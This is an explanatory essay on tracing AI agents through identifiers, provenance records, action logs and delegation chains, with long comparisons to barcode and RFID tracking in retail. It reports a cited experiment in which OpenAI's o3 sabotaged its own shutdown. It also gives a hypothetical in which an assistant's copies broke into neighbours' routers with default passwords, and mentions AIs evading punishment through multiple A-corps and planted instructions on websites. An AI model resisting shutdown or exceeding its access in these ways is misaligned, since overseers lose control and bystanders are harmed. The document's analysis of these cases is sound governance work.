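# Traceability for AI agents: do identifiers, provenance records and action logs make wide deployment possible?

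## What does it mean to trace an AI agent, and what is claimed for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent can search for a flight to Lisbon, choose one and pay for it, rather than just describe flights as a chatbot would. Traceability means being able to establish afterwards which agent did what, for whom and with what authority. This requires someone to create records while the agent is working, because a run may last seconds and otherwise leave nothing behind except its effects.

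Most agents in business use still work inside one organisation or under tight restrictions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found two common patterns in mid-2026: internal tools whose output a person or a program can check, such as coding assistants, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job, such as extracting information from submitted documents. In both cases, one organisation controls every agent and can keep every record. Problems arise when its agents deal with someone else's agents, because its controls don't cover them.

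### The terms

Many copies of the same agent can run at once, and they can behave differently. An agent instance is one running copy, with its own user, history, tools and permissions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, liken it to a numbered process on a computer, where one program may be running five times for five people. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs it. These are often different: a traveller may be the principal of an assistant that a software company operates. (Much of the literature writes "user" and "deployer" for roughly this pair.)

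An agent identifier is a label that picks out an agent or an instance of one and can link to facts about it, as an aircraft's tail number links to its maintenance history. The label alone doesn't identify a person behind the agent, so several proposals add identity binding, which links the agent to a legal person whose name need not be public. An action log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, such as tool calls, approvals and messages. A provenance record shows which inputs, components and parties an action or output came from. The general public learned of provenance through deepfakes, where the worry was whether an image was authentic. Wee (2026) observes in *Trust by design* that agents instead require verifying what a system did and under whose authority.

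Accountability is harder to define. In the sense that matters to a person with a complaint, it means that someone must answer for an action to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. But *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites substantial evidence that disciplines share no definition. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which means leaving enough trustworthy evidence to judge an action afterwards. It defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations, which makes its claim close to true by definition. Under the fuller definition, evidence is only one part of accountability, and a legal system could sometimes do without much of it, for instance by making operators liable whatever their agents' logs contain.

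### A flight that went wrong

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is an unendorsed individual draft, still in progress, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It gives an example that shows what the records are for. A user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She gets a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. She wants a refund but cannot tell which of the three agents is at fault.

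Several explanations fit these facts. Her own agent may have dropped the word "cheap" when it passed on the request. The agency's agent may have received the word and ignored it in favour of a fare with a better commission. The airline's agent may have had only business class left and sold it without saying so. Or all three may have worked from an out-of-date price list. Each explanation points to a different culprit, and every company in the chain has an obvious interest in one that blames someone else.

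| Question | Record that answers it | What she cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent identifier | Which agent, and which running copy of it, chose the business-class fare |
| For whom? | Identity binding | Which company stands behind that agent, and so whom to ask for a refund |
| With what permission? | Record of delegated authority | Whether her price limit existed, and whether it reached the agency and the airline |
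| On what information? | Provenance record | Whether the agents relied on her request, a stale price list or a stranger's planted instruction |
| What happened, in what order? | Action log | At which step a cheap flight became an expensive one |

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes on whose behalf an agent acts, from delegation, which limits the authority it receives. The airline could know that the request came from this traveller without knowing that she had set a limit of 200 euros. The delegation chain, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed, therefore has to include the limit as well as her name.

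Some of these records can also be useful before the purchase. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want any service to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions it needs. In their example, also a flight purchase, a user could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stick to a budget, but she would then depend on the agent being reliable and resistant to attack. They would rather have the booking service hold the card securely and enforce an explicit spending limit. This would have blocked an over-budget ticket, which a record of the limit could only help her dispute afterwards.

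The information question comes up often. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases into types of failure, and 224 of them involve unclear provenance, meaning that users could not tell where information came from, what a system had generated or retrieved, or whether a human had checked it. In one case, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by scraping their websites without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailer's own site. An agent shopping from such a listing could follow its instructions exactly and still buy the wrong thing.

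Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every party record its own behaviour and attach a shared identifier, so that an auditor can later put the pieces together. Their draft has four types of record:

- interaction records, for the user's requests and approvals;
- action records, for what took effect on another system;
- delegation records, for who passed which authority to whom;
- authorization transition records, for how permissions changed along the way.

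With these, an auditor could compare the request that the traveller's agent sent with the request that the agency received, then make the same comparison at the next link. The paper acknowledges that a hostile service may refuse to record what happened at its end, that the operators may all collude, and that the architecture does not make the underlying model do what its user wants.

A complete trail doesn't settle the dispute either. It might show that economy class had sold out and that the agency's agent took the cheapest seat left, but people could still disagree about whether "cheap flight" permitted that. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), which is about software delivery, distinguishes where a thing came from and how things relate from whether the evidence available at the time justified the step. Someone has to judge whether the step was justified, and someone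 has to be able to order the refund.

### Where the idea came from

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, opened the discussion with a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. The paper proposed, among other remedies, a ledger of the agent's actions for the user to read and a unique identifier for each agent instance, similar to a business registration, with information about the person it acts for. Shavit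 and colleagues wanted identification to stay optional in many circumstances, but expected banks and other third parties to demand it when the stakes were high. They hoped that the risk of being traced would deter people from using agents to do harm.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) widened this into a programme of agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It called for further study before anyone implemented the programme, partly because information about an agent that does a person's errands may amount to information about the person. A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the identifier in more detail and attached it to each instance of a system, since two copies can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one. It recommended that a payment service might limit the rate of requests from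 agents without an ID but should still serve them.

These early papers mostly treated traceability as a way to govern agents and deal with the harm they cause. In 2025 a second argument became prominent, that traceability would also help bring agents into wider use. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that without visibility, consumers are unlikely to trust agents with consequential activities. The infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues goes further, making the comparison that has shaped the debate since.

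That comparison is with HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check, by means of a certificate, that the site really belongs to the domain it claims. Secure payment over HTTPS, they argue, enables an e-commerce market worth trillions of dollars, and protocols that tie an agent's actions to a user could likewise reduce barriers to the adoption of agents. Browsers flag sites that lack HTTPS; in the same way, a certification system could warn agents away from counterparts that lack safeguards. (Inventory tracking in retail invites a similar comparison.)

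The HTTPS analogy is partly sound, because strangers trade more readily when an easy shared check replaces private investigation. But HTTPS helps only before and during a purchase. It keeps no history of who ordered what, so a shopper in a dispute relies on receipts, the card company and consumer law. In the flight case, HTTPS resembles the credential that the agency could check before selling the ticket, but has little in common with the log that the traveller needs afterwards.

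The history of HTTPS does not support the strongest claims either. According to the 2024 paper on IDs, HTTPS became the norm gradually and without central enforcement, as people became aware of its benefits and browsers, search engines and others pushed for it. Much of the web worked without it in the meantime, though card payments could hardly have done so. Certificates can also mislead. The infrastructure paper cites evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

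### Three versions of the claim

Claims for traceability vary widely in strength, sometimes within one paper. The strict version is that agents cannot spread without it. The enabling version is that it makes a stranger's agent easier to trust. Sceptics answer that it adds paperwork with little return. All three positions concern how far agents spread and how much effort and expense that takes. Whether traceability makes their spread safer is a separate question. Logs that reassure customers but that nobody reads would speed adoption without preventing harm, while an identification rule that drives away fraudsters might slow adoption but prevent a good deal of harm.

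Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, come closest to the strict version. They say a lack of trust is holding back adoption, because users, organisations and regulators hesitate to give serious authority to systems whose actions leave no traceable record. Widespread use without such records would refute this, and their own background section seems to report such use. They cite a McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents were scaling up agentic systems and another 39% were experimenting, and a PwC survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents. They also maintain that no current framework produces the provenance they have in mind. If the surveys and this claim are both right, agents are spreading without that provenance. Their conclusion, though, is that provenance is necessary for *responsible*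 agentic AI, which is a claim about how agents ought to spread.

A narrower version of the strict claim may still be true. Without traceability, agents may do well inside firms but fail to spread to dealings between strangers, where no contract or common rulebook covers both sides. This claim would gain support if services turned away agents that could not show whom they act for, and if firms that say missing records are holding them back deployed agents once the records existed. A large and lasting trade between unidentified agents would count against it. Reid and colleagues already see consumer agents, whose owners have no risk department to consult, starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

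The enabling version of the claim assumes that people deal more willingly with a stranger when they expect some recourse, as passengers accept a ride from a driver whose identity the ride-hailing company has checked. Testing this requires checking whether identified agents get more access, better terms or fewer manual checks than similar agents without identification. A simultaneous rise in identifiers and transactions would be weak evidence, because a busy market increases both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the infrastructure paper that an agent ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it.

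*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a discouraging early result for ERC-8004, a protocol that gives agents portable identities and public feedback on blockchains so that they can assess unfamiliar counterparts without a central intermediary. Adoption was fast, but most of the registered identities never became active agents. On Ethereum, 53% of them lacked a URI, the address that should lead to a description of the agent, as did 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Issuing identifiers does not by itself produce working agents, let alone trade. It is still unknown whether an identifier helps once a buyer or seller insists on seeing one.

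Hu and colleagues acknowledge that traceability can be a burden, since instrumentation and verification cost money, favour wealthy companies and may slow the deployment of useful systems. They reply that distrust is what holds agents back and that provenance builds trust. They cite research on autonomous vehicles, where cities that put safety and transparency first sped up deployment. This is evidence for safety and transparency in general, but it does not show that detailed provenance records would have the same effect.

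Tracing appears to add little computing time. Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it, a delay nobody booking a flight would notice. The other burdens are larger. Chan and colleagues point out in the visibility paper that more detailed logs cost the operator more, take more expertise to analyse and raise more serious privacy concerns.

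The burden view would be right if disputes and investigations ended the same way with or without the records. Suppose the records prove that the agency's agent left out the traveller's price limit, but the agency's terms of service protect it from liability for its agent's mistakes. The traveller would know what happened but still get no refund for her business-class ticket. If such proof does lead to refunds, or if companies that keep good records settle complaints faster and pay less for insurance, the burden view is mostly wrong.

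## What did tracking goods do for retail?

Shops, including supermarkets, operated without machine-readable tracking for most of their history, so the strict claim that an industry cannot spread without traceability is false for retail as a whole. Tracking may still have let retail grow larger, or offer more, than it otherwise would have. Most of the evidence concerns barcodes and radio tags. Barcodes spread to nearly every packaged product. In 2003, Walmart told its largest suppliers to adopt radio tags, but the tags stalled in general merchandise and later did better in clothing.

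### The barcode

Equipment makers were developing scanners with individual supermarket chains, RCA with Kroger and Sylvania with Stop & Shop, before a common product code existed. According to a Richmond Fed history of the barcode, the lack of a standard code was the obstacle. Food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed one in the early 1970s, without government oversight.

*Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) describes the original Universal Product Code (UPC) as two five-digit numbers. An industry council sold each member company the first number, called the company prefix, for a one-off fee. The company chose the second number itself, using a different one for each product, size, colour or flavour. Two companies could therefore never use the same full code by accident, and a company could launch a new flavour without asking anyone for a number. At the till, a scanner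 reads the code and the shop's computer looks up the product and its price. Every tin of the same soup carries the same code, which suits the shop because it doesn't matter which tin a customer takes.

Manufacturers gained little from printing codes until shops had scanners, and shops gained little from scanners until most packets had codes. Registration cost up to about $10,000 for the largest companies, which also had to redesign their labels and sometimes buy more precise printing equipment. An early scanning system for a supermarket with several tills cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars. By mid-1975, half the items in a supermarket, by volume, had codes, but only thirty stores were scanning them. The council thought the system needed codes on 75% of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets to reach critical mass. More than 90% of grocery products had codes by 1980, but shops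 did not reach about 10,000 scanner installations until around 1984.

The designers expected retailers to get most of the benefit and suppliers to bear significant costs. Manufacturers joined anyway, partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise impose its own symbol.

Basker and Simcoe tested whether adoption by some firms made adoption more attractive to others. They had no full record of which shops owned scanners, so they instead measured how many other manufacturers selling through the same kinds of shop had registered. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure doubled a manufacturer's chance of registering in a given year, from 0.34% to 0.67%. Registrations by manufacturers in the same postal area had no comparable effect, which counts against the idea that firms were just copying their neighbours.

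### Which came first, the code or the growth?

The direct gain for shops was modest. Emek Basker estimated in a 2012 study that labour productivity in grocery stores rose 4.5% in the first years after they installed scanners. Stores that sold more packaged goods gained more, as expected, since loose vegetables and fresh meat rarely had codes.

For manufacturers, Basker and Simcoe linked UPC registrations to census records of about 779,300 firms between 1975 and 1992. They matched each firm that registered with an unregistered firm of similar size and past growth. Registration was associated with 13% more employment and 10% more revenue. The chance of applying for a new trademark in a given year, which they use as a sign of new products, rose by 4.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6% across all firms. They found no gain in manufacturing productivity.

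If manufacturers with codes grew without becoming more productive, they must have won their extra orders some other way. Basker and Simcoe think that some came from rivals without codes, because large chains preferred suppliers whose goods they could scan. The gains of individual firms therefore overstate the code's benefit to the industry as a whole. Anyone studying agents could overstate the benefit of identifiers in the same way, because operators with recognised identifiers might win business from operators without them while total business stays the same.

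Manufacturers' employment rose by about 10% in the year they registered for a code and by another 10% over the next two years. New technology rarely makes a factory hire so quickly. More likely, a manufacturer won a large order, or expected one, and registered because the retail chain required a code. Basker and Simcoe consider it as likely that demand led firms to adopt the code as that the code led to the demand. But they ran the same test on similar firms in the same broad industries that never registered, and found no such jump. They infer that firms needed the code to grow by supplying large retailers, even where it did not cause the order.

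That is a strong claim about one route to growth, though weaker than "no growth without tracking". It resembles the narrower claim that agents could do well inside firms without traceability but would need it to deal with strangers.

Across the whole economy, it is harder to tell whether barcodes or growth came first. Basker and Simcoe observe in a summary of their research that most accounts of the retail boom stress scanning and automated stock control, though little large-sample evidence existed. New grocery products, grocery trademarks and the number of products in a typical supermarket started to grow faster around 1980, as scanners spread. Imports also rose more in industries with more UPC adoption, by 6–7% for a one-standard-deviation increase. But the increase in products or imports could have come first, since having more new or foreign products to handle is a reason to buy a scanner.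 Large manufacturers were the earliest to register for UPCs. In 1975, only about 5% of food manufacturers had registered, but they accounted for about 60% of employment in the industry. These manufacturers were already large when they adopted the code, which then made some kinds of further growth easier.

### Walmart's radio tags

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag sends a number when radio waves from a reader power it. The reader needs no line of sight and can read hundreds of tags at once. The number can identify a single case of goods, whereas a barcode identifies only the kind of product.

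A later update of *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* (Hardgrave, Waller and Miller, 2005) includes the history of one tagged case. The case reached a distribution centre on 4 August 2006, left on 9 August and arrived at a store about twelve hours later. On 11 August it went out to the sales floor at 15:01, came back at 15:47 and entered the box crusher at 15:49. This history looks a lot like an action log, but the readers detected only the cardboard box. The store had to infer that an employee had put the contents on the shelf during the 46 minutes the box was on the sales floor.

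*Can RFID save brick-and-mortar retailers after all?* (O'Connor, 2014) reports that Linda Dillman, Walmart's chief information officer, announced in June 2003 that suppliers would have to put RFID tags on pallets and cases. The top 100 suppliers had until January 2005 to start with goods bound for the Dallas area. IndustryWeek reported that suppliers had collectively spent $250 million, as estimated by the consultancy AMR Research, and that many were more convinced than ever that they would not benefit. They complied mainly because they feared losing Walmart as a customer. RFID also had trouble with ordinary groceries, since metal reflects radio waves and liquid absorbs them.

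Suppliers that complied out of fear did the minimum. AMR Research estimated that compliance would cost a large supplier $1 million to $3 million, while a full system that the supplier could use itself would cost $13 million to $23 million. Forrester, another consultancy, expected most suppliers to "slap and ship", meaning they would stick tags on cases in the distribution center. A supplier that did this paid for every tag but learned nothing about its own factory or warehouse, because the goods had already been through most of the process by the time they were tagged.

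Four years after the announcement, about 600 of Walmart's roughly 60,000 suppliers were involved, according to Baseline's *Wal-Mart's Faltering RFID Initiative*. The company had equipped five distribution centres, though it had hoped to equip as many as twelve by January 2006. Simon Langford, who headed the programme, said Walmart had changed its strategy "to provide more benefits to our suppliers". Computerworld's *Some suppliers gain from failed Wal-Mart RFID edict* later described the mandate as abandoned, at least temporarily. Walmart's sales kept growing throughout, so the company did not depend on the tags.

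RFID tags could help keep shelves stocked, though. Hardgrave, Waller and Miller ran a 29-week study for Walmart in 2005, in 12 stores with RFID and 12 without. Outside staff scanned every empty shelf space daily, without knowing which products had tags. The analysis followed 4,554 tagged products. In the RFID stores, the weekly average of empty spaces for these products fell from 474 to 352, or 26%. In the comparison stores it fell from 408 to 387, or 5%, perhaps because of other Walmart initiatives or because employees work differently under daily inspection. The difference between the two declines gives an estimated RFID effect of about 21 percentage points.

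A second comparison, within the RFID stores, supports this. Empty spaces fell by about 5.1 a week for tagged products and by 1.2 for similar products without tags, so a good manager or a quiet season can't easily explain the difference. But Walmart commissioned the work, and Langford himself co-wrote the published version, Hardgrave, Langford and colleagues (2008), *Measuring the Impact of RFID on Out of Stocks at Wal-Mart*. The main comparison also leaves out five test stores that stopped receiving tagged goods partway through. The study counted empty shelf spaces, so it does not show that the savings covered the suppliers' costs.

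### When the record is wrong

A shop's computer can show an exact stock count for every product even when most of those counts are wrong. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. The records differed from the actual stock by an average of five units per product, about a third of what was on the shelf.

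These errors have ordinary causes, such as theft. An employee who can't find a product sets its stock record to zero while a full case sits in the back room. A customer buys three tins of one soup and three of another, and the cashier scans the first tin six times. The receipt total may be right, but both stock records are now wrong by three.

Some errors then perpetuate themselves. If the record shows three jars but the shelf is empty, the automatic system doesn't order more. With no jars to sell, no sale corrects the record, so the shelf may stay empty until someone counts the stock.

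Almost two decades later, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared records with physical counts for about 24,000 products in 11 British supermarkets and again found that about 65% of the records were wrong. Correcting the records after a full count raised a store's sales by about 11% over two months. All of the increase came from products whose records had shown more stock than there was. The 11% comes from comparing two matched city-centre stores, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

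The share of wrong records can also overstate the problem. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, interviewed 25 retail executives and found little agreement on how to measure accuracy. The most common measures count a record as either right or wrong, but an error of five tins hardly matters to a shop that sells hundreds. Retail evidently grew huge with records that were good enough for reordering stock, but settling a dispute over one particular flight requires an accurate record of that flight.

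Radio tags removed only some of the errors in stock records. Hardgrave, Aloysius and Goyal (2010), in *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, had an outside firm count air fresheners, candles and similar products daily for 23 weeks in 13 stores. All 13 had tag readers, but only eight used the data to correct their records. For example, if the record showed 11 units and a reader had just detected an unopened case of 24 in the back room, the system could raise the number. The average error in the corrected records fell from about 7.1 units to 5.3, or 26% (the match with the empty-shelf result is a coincidence). The experiment dealt only with records that showed too little stock. A follow-up in 62 stores found that the benefit varied across five product categories.

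Clothing suited the technology better. Forrester had advised Walmart early on to narrow its mandate to products with little metal or liquid, especially expensive ones such as clothing, prescription drugs and DVDs. Expensive items can justify more expensive tags. A logistics expert told Knowledge at Wharton that a can of cola needs a tag that costs about a penny, while a $3 million missile can justify a $100 one. A 20-cent tag would add 1% to the cost of a $20 shirt and 20% to that of a $1 tin. Shirts also come in many sizes and colours, so a shop can have plenty of them and still lack the one a customer wants. A clothing chain that sells its own brand both pays for the tag and gets the sale.

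### When tracking paid

Four conditions separate the successes from the failures, though three cases are too few to show which of them mattered most.

The first is a common standard. A manufacturer could print one UPC for every chain in the country, while Walmart's suppliers had to buy tags before the standards had settled. Kmart and Walmart had also required their clothing suppliers to use barcodes, in 1983 and 1987, and those mandates did not fail. By then the code was a decade old, and grocery suppliers and shops had already shown that it worked.

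Data capture also has to be automatic, because people who have to stop work to fill in a record will sometimes fill it in wrongly or not at all. A cashier scans an item to get its price, and the same scan records the sale, so the record takes no extra effort. In the stock-accuracy experiment, manual corrections were a major source of error, and they fell by 41% once the system made adjustments automatically.

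Somebody also has to need the data every day. The empty-shelf result came from an automatic list that told employees which boxes to carry out to the shelves, not from knowing where the boxes were. Tagged products made up less than 10% of a store's range but at first 25–30% of the items on its restocking lists, because the system found gaps that employees had missed. Daily use also exposes mistakes, since an employee sent to fetch a box that isn't there finds out that the record is wrong. If nobody opens an agent's log until there is a lawsuit, its mistakes won't be corrected this way.

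Finally, those who bear the cost have to gain something. Two of Walmart's suppliers show how much the gain depends on what they do with the data. Texas Instruments tagged only its shipments to Walmart, spent under half a million dollars and regarded the money as the price of a good relationship with a customer. Daisy Brand, a dairy company, had built a stock system for its own pallets within five months of complying, and its workers no longer had to take notes as goods moved. For agents, this condition looks the hardest to meet. A booking agency that keeps a detailed log pays for storage and may give a traveller the proof she needs to claim a refund from the agency. The agency has little reason to keep a good log unless the log also attracts customers or protects the agency from false claims.

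### How agents differ from goods

Most of the differences between agents and retail goods make agents harder to track, but some make it easier. Agents' actions are already digital, so there is no tag to buy for each one and no metal packaging to block the signal.

Because goods do not act, a shop mostly needs to know what a thing is, where it is and how many there are. The traveller with the business-class ticket needs to know what an agent did and whether it had permission. No stock system records permission, because goods never need it. Goods also do not copy themselves, but an operator can start a thousand instances of an agent under one label.

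Goods also don't delegate. A case of soup stays the same as it moves from factory to warehouse to shop, so scanning it at each stop is enough. The traveller's request, however, could change on the way. Recording each handoff would show that the agency received the request at 15:01, but not whether it still included the word "cheap".

An agent can also help conceal what it did, which goods cannot do. Stolen goods are found missing at the next count, but an agent can omit an action from its own log, and its operator can delete the entry or run the agent without an identifier. Retailers discovered that most of their records were wrong only because someone could count what was on the shelf. For the request that the booking agency received, the agency's own log may be the only record to check.

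## What should an agent's identifier identify?

An identifier can refer to a type of product, as a barcode on soup does, or to a single case of it, as a radio tag can. An agent's identifier could refer to more levels than these. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model, a harness (the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back) and a scaffold of tools and memory. One company may train the model, another may sell a product that runs on it, and an operator may add instructions and start a thousand copies. Someone who asks "which agent did this?" could mean the model, the product, the configured version, the running instance or the person behind it.

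Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that confusing such levels leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. A model that runs under two different sets of instructions, for example, is one model but two agents. In a 2026 Gravitee survey that they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to a service. The service's records don't distinguish between agents that share a key.

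### Seventeen copies and a borrowed model

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The householder accepts, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult a service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7. Small agents built on Qwen, an open-source model, probe nearby routers and consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs. Three months later, the FBI visits because the house has been using its neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. One or more of the AI agents had gained access by entering default passwords.

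The only lead is an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which authorised one of the routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. What the investigators could learn depends on the kind of identifier this agent carried, assuming the identifier was genuine and not just a name any program could give.

| Identifier for | What investigators would learn | What they still would not know |
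|---|---|---|
| The model | A Claude 6.1 model authorised the route | Whose copy it was, since a great many customers use the same model |
| The product | Whether it ran inside the household's assistant or inside MeshBoost's service | Which customer it was working for, and under what instructions |
| The configured version | Its instructions and tools, including any rule against joining other networks | Which of the copies with this configuration acted |
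| The running instance | Which copy acted, and so which messages to look for | On whose behalf, unless a further record links the copy to a person |
| The person behind it | Whom to question and perhaps sue | Whether the fault lay with a copy, with GPT-7's advice or with MeshBoost's data |

The search becomes harder when Claude hands work to GPT-7, because the model, the product and the instance number all change even though the work is still for the same householder. Investigators who start from the GPT-7 instance can trace the work back to the house only if that instance's record includes the number of the Claude copy that called it, or some link to the householder.

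The right level also depends on what the identifier is used for. A developer looking for a fault that affects thousands of homes needs an identifier for the model and version. A service that wants to block one runaway copy without cutting off the other seventeen Claudes needs one for the instance, and the defence contractor's lawyers need one for a person.

### Binding, certification and agent IDs

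Chan and colleagues divide the work among three kinds of infrastructure, one of which is identity binding. In identity binding, someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which leads to the driver through a registry. Binding gives a victim someone to pursue, and it can also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

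Logins already help link an agent's actions to an identity at a bank, which has to check who its customers are. Elsewhere, a login may lead only to a pseudonymous account, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. Attaching a name to what an agent produces is also unreliable, because people can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and disclose it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary's records could still leak, and less anonymity could put some users at risk. It is also unsettled how finely actions should be linked to an identity. Linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, so it may be better to link groups of actions.

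Certification covers claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or whether it deletes confidential information after use. People need ways to make, check and revoke these claims. In the household case, a certificate might state that a copy could read network settings but not change them. Claims about tools are fairly easy to check, but claims about how the agent will behave may be impossible to verify and can go out of date as the agent keeps running. Certifiers can also fail to do their job. TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company mentioned earlier, often did none of the checks it claimed to make.

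An agent ID labels one instance and can carry its certificates and a link to the identity bound to the agent. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, their IDs could link the pieces back to the original agent. A service could also use an ID to suspend one instance. Existing substitutes do less because a login token usually works for only one service, and an IP address can change or be shared by several users.

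IDs create risks. Attackers can steal them, and an attacker who learns which websites a valuable agent visits can plant malicious instructions there. A website that also serves ordinary programs can't easily require IDs, because those programs don't have any.

IDs are still necessary with binding. From binding alone, the FBI would learn that the householder was behind all eighteen Claudes but not which one authorised the route.

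### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and his co-authors use "thin identity" for the link between an AI's actions and a human principal, which is roughly what identity binding provides. Their more ambitious "thick identity" would sort AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish the agents themselves. They count a system as having goals if it behaves as if it were pursuing something, and they don't claim that it is conscious.

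Arbel and colleagues begin their argument with cases where the human could not reasonably have prevented the harm. If a Walmart employee murders several people, a court may hold Walmart liable for careless hiring or supervision, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the deaths most easily. An agent likewise makes many decisions that its owner never sees. Since capable agents already change their plans when an action becomes costly or impossible, Arbel and colleagues expect them to respond to fines and confiscation too.

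A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whatever happens and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing Anna alone still achieves nothing, because Betty carries on for both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, though their bodies are the same in both. By this reasoning, the eighteen Claudes are one agent if they all work towards the same result and it doesn't matter which of them achieves it, but eighteen if each pursues its own success.

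Nobody can currently find this out by inspecting a model. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but it falls far short of a method courts could use to count agents.

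### The algorithmic corporation

They propose to avoid the counting problem by creating a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, while AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its number, owners and the cryptographic keys that let others check its credentials.

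In the household case, the main Claude would hold the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and give narrower permissions to its copies and to GPT-7. One copy could inspect network settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and GPT-7 could only observe. If a copy used an A-corp credential to buy something, the purchase would legally be the A-corp's, and the A-corp could not argue that the copy had exceeded its authority. The A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

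Thick identity would then emerge from financial incentives, according to Arbel and colleagues, who call A-corps "markets for personal identity". An AI needs computing power and other resources to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds them. An AI manager therefore has reason to share control only with AIs that pursue the same goals. AIs with different goals would squander the assets and the A-corp would fail, so over time the surviving A-corps should behave like coherent agents.

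The scheme has a serious gap in Arbel and colleagues' own example. A copy that bought a service from MeshBoost would have to show a credential, but it could enter a neighbour's router through a default password without showing one. Under the proposal, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if someone used its certificate. The intrusion could therefore leave no signature to trace, and investigators would again be looking for an unknown program. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check agents' credentials, partly because accidents happen to strangers who never chose to deal with the agent. That would help with banks and shops, but a badly secured router still wouldn't check credentials.

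Deterrence is also uncertain. The household's copies finished their work in twenty minutes, and the FBI arrived three months later. A fine would matter to the AI then managing the A-corp only if it still had a use for the money. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of human personalities, conjectures that an agent that can be reset or duplicated, and behaves with that in mind, will not durably behave like one that faces irrevocable consequences. The paper proposes an experiment to test this. If the conjecture holds for commercial agents, confiscating an A-corp's assets may deter less than the comparison with human companies suggests.

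One AI could also spread its goals over several A-corps and let one of them take the punishment. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital would make each new A-corp expensive, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an AI determined to evade punishment may need only two or three A-corps, and Arbel and colleagues also observe that people hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

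Desai and Riedl (2026) start from software engineering instead of the law of human agents. They argue that existing designs, especially the separation between a client that makes requests and a server that decides whether to grant them, address several of the worries about agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. A properly secured router would have refused all eighteen Claudes, regardless of how many agents they were.

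These objections don't defeat the case for thin identity, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what AIs pursue. An A-corp might still be useful as a lasting name for a changing group of instances, even if fines didn't deter AIs at all. The evidence for thick identity is much weaker, and consists mostly of laboratory tests, an online simulation of how models respond to legal incentives, and analogies with companies.

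### Who would keep the register?

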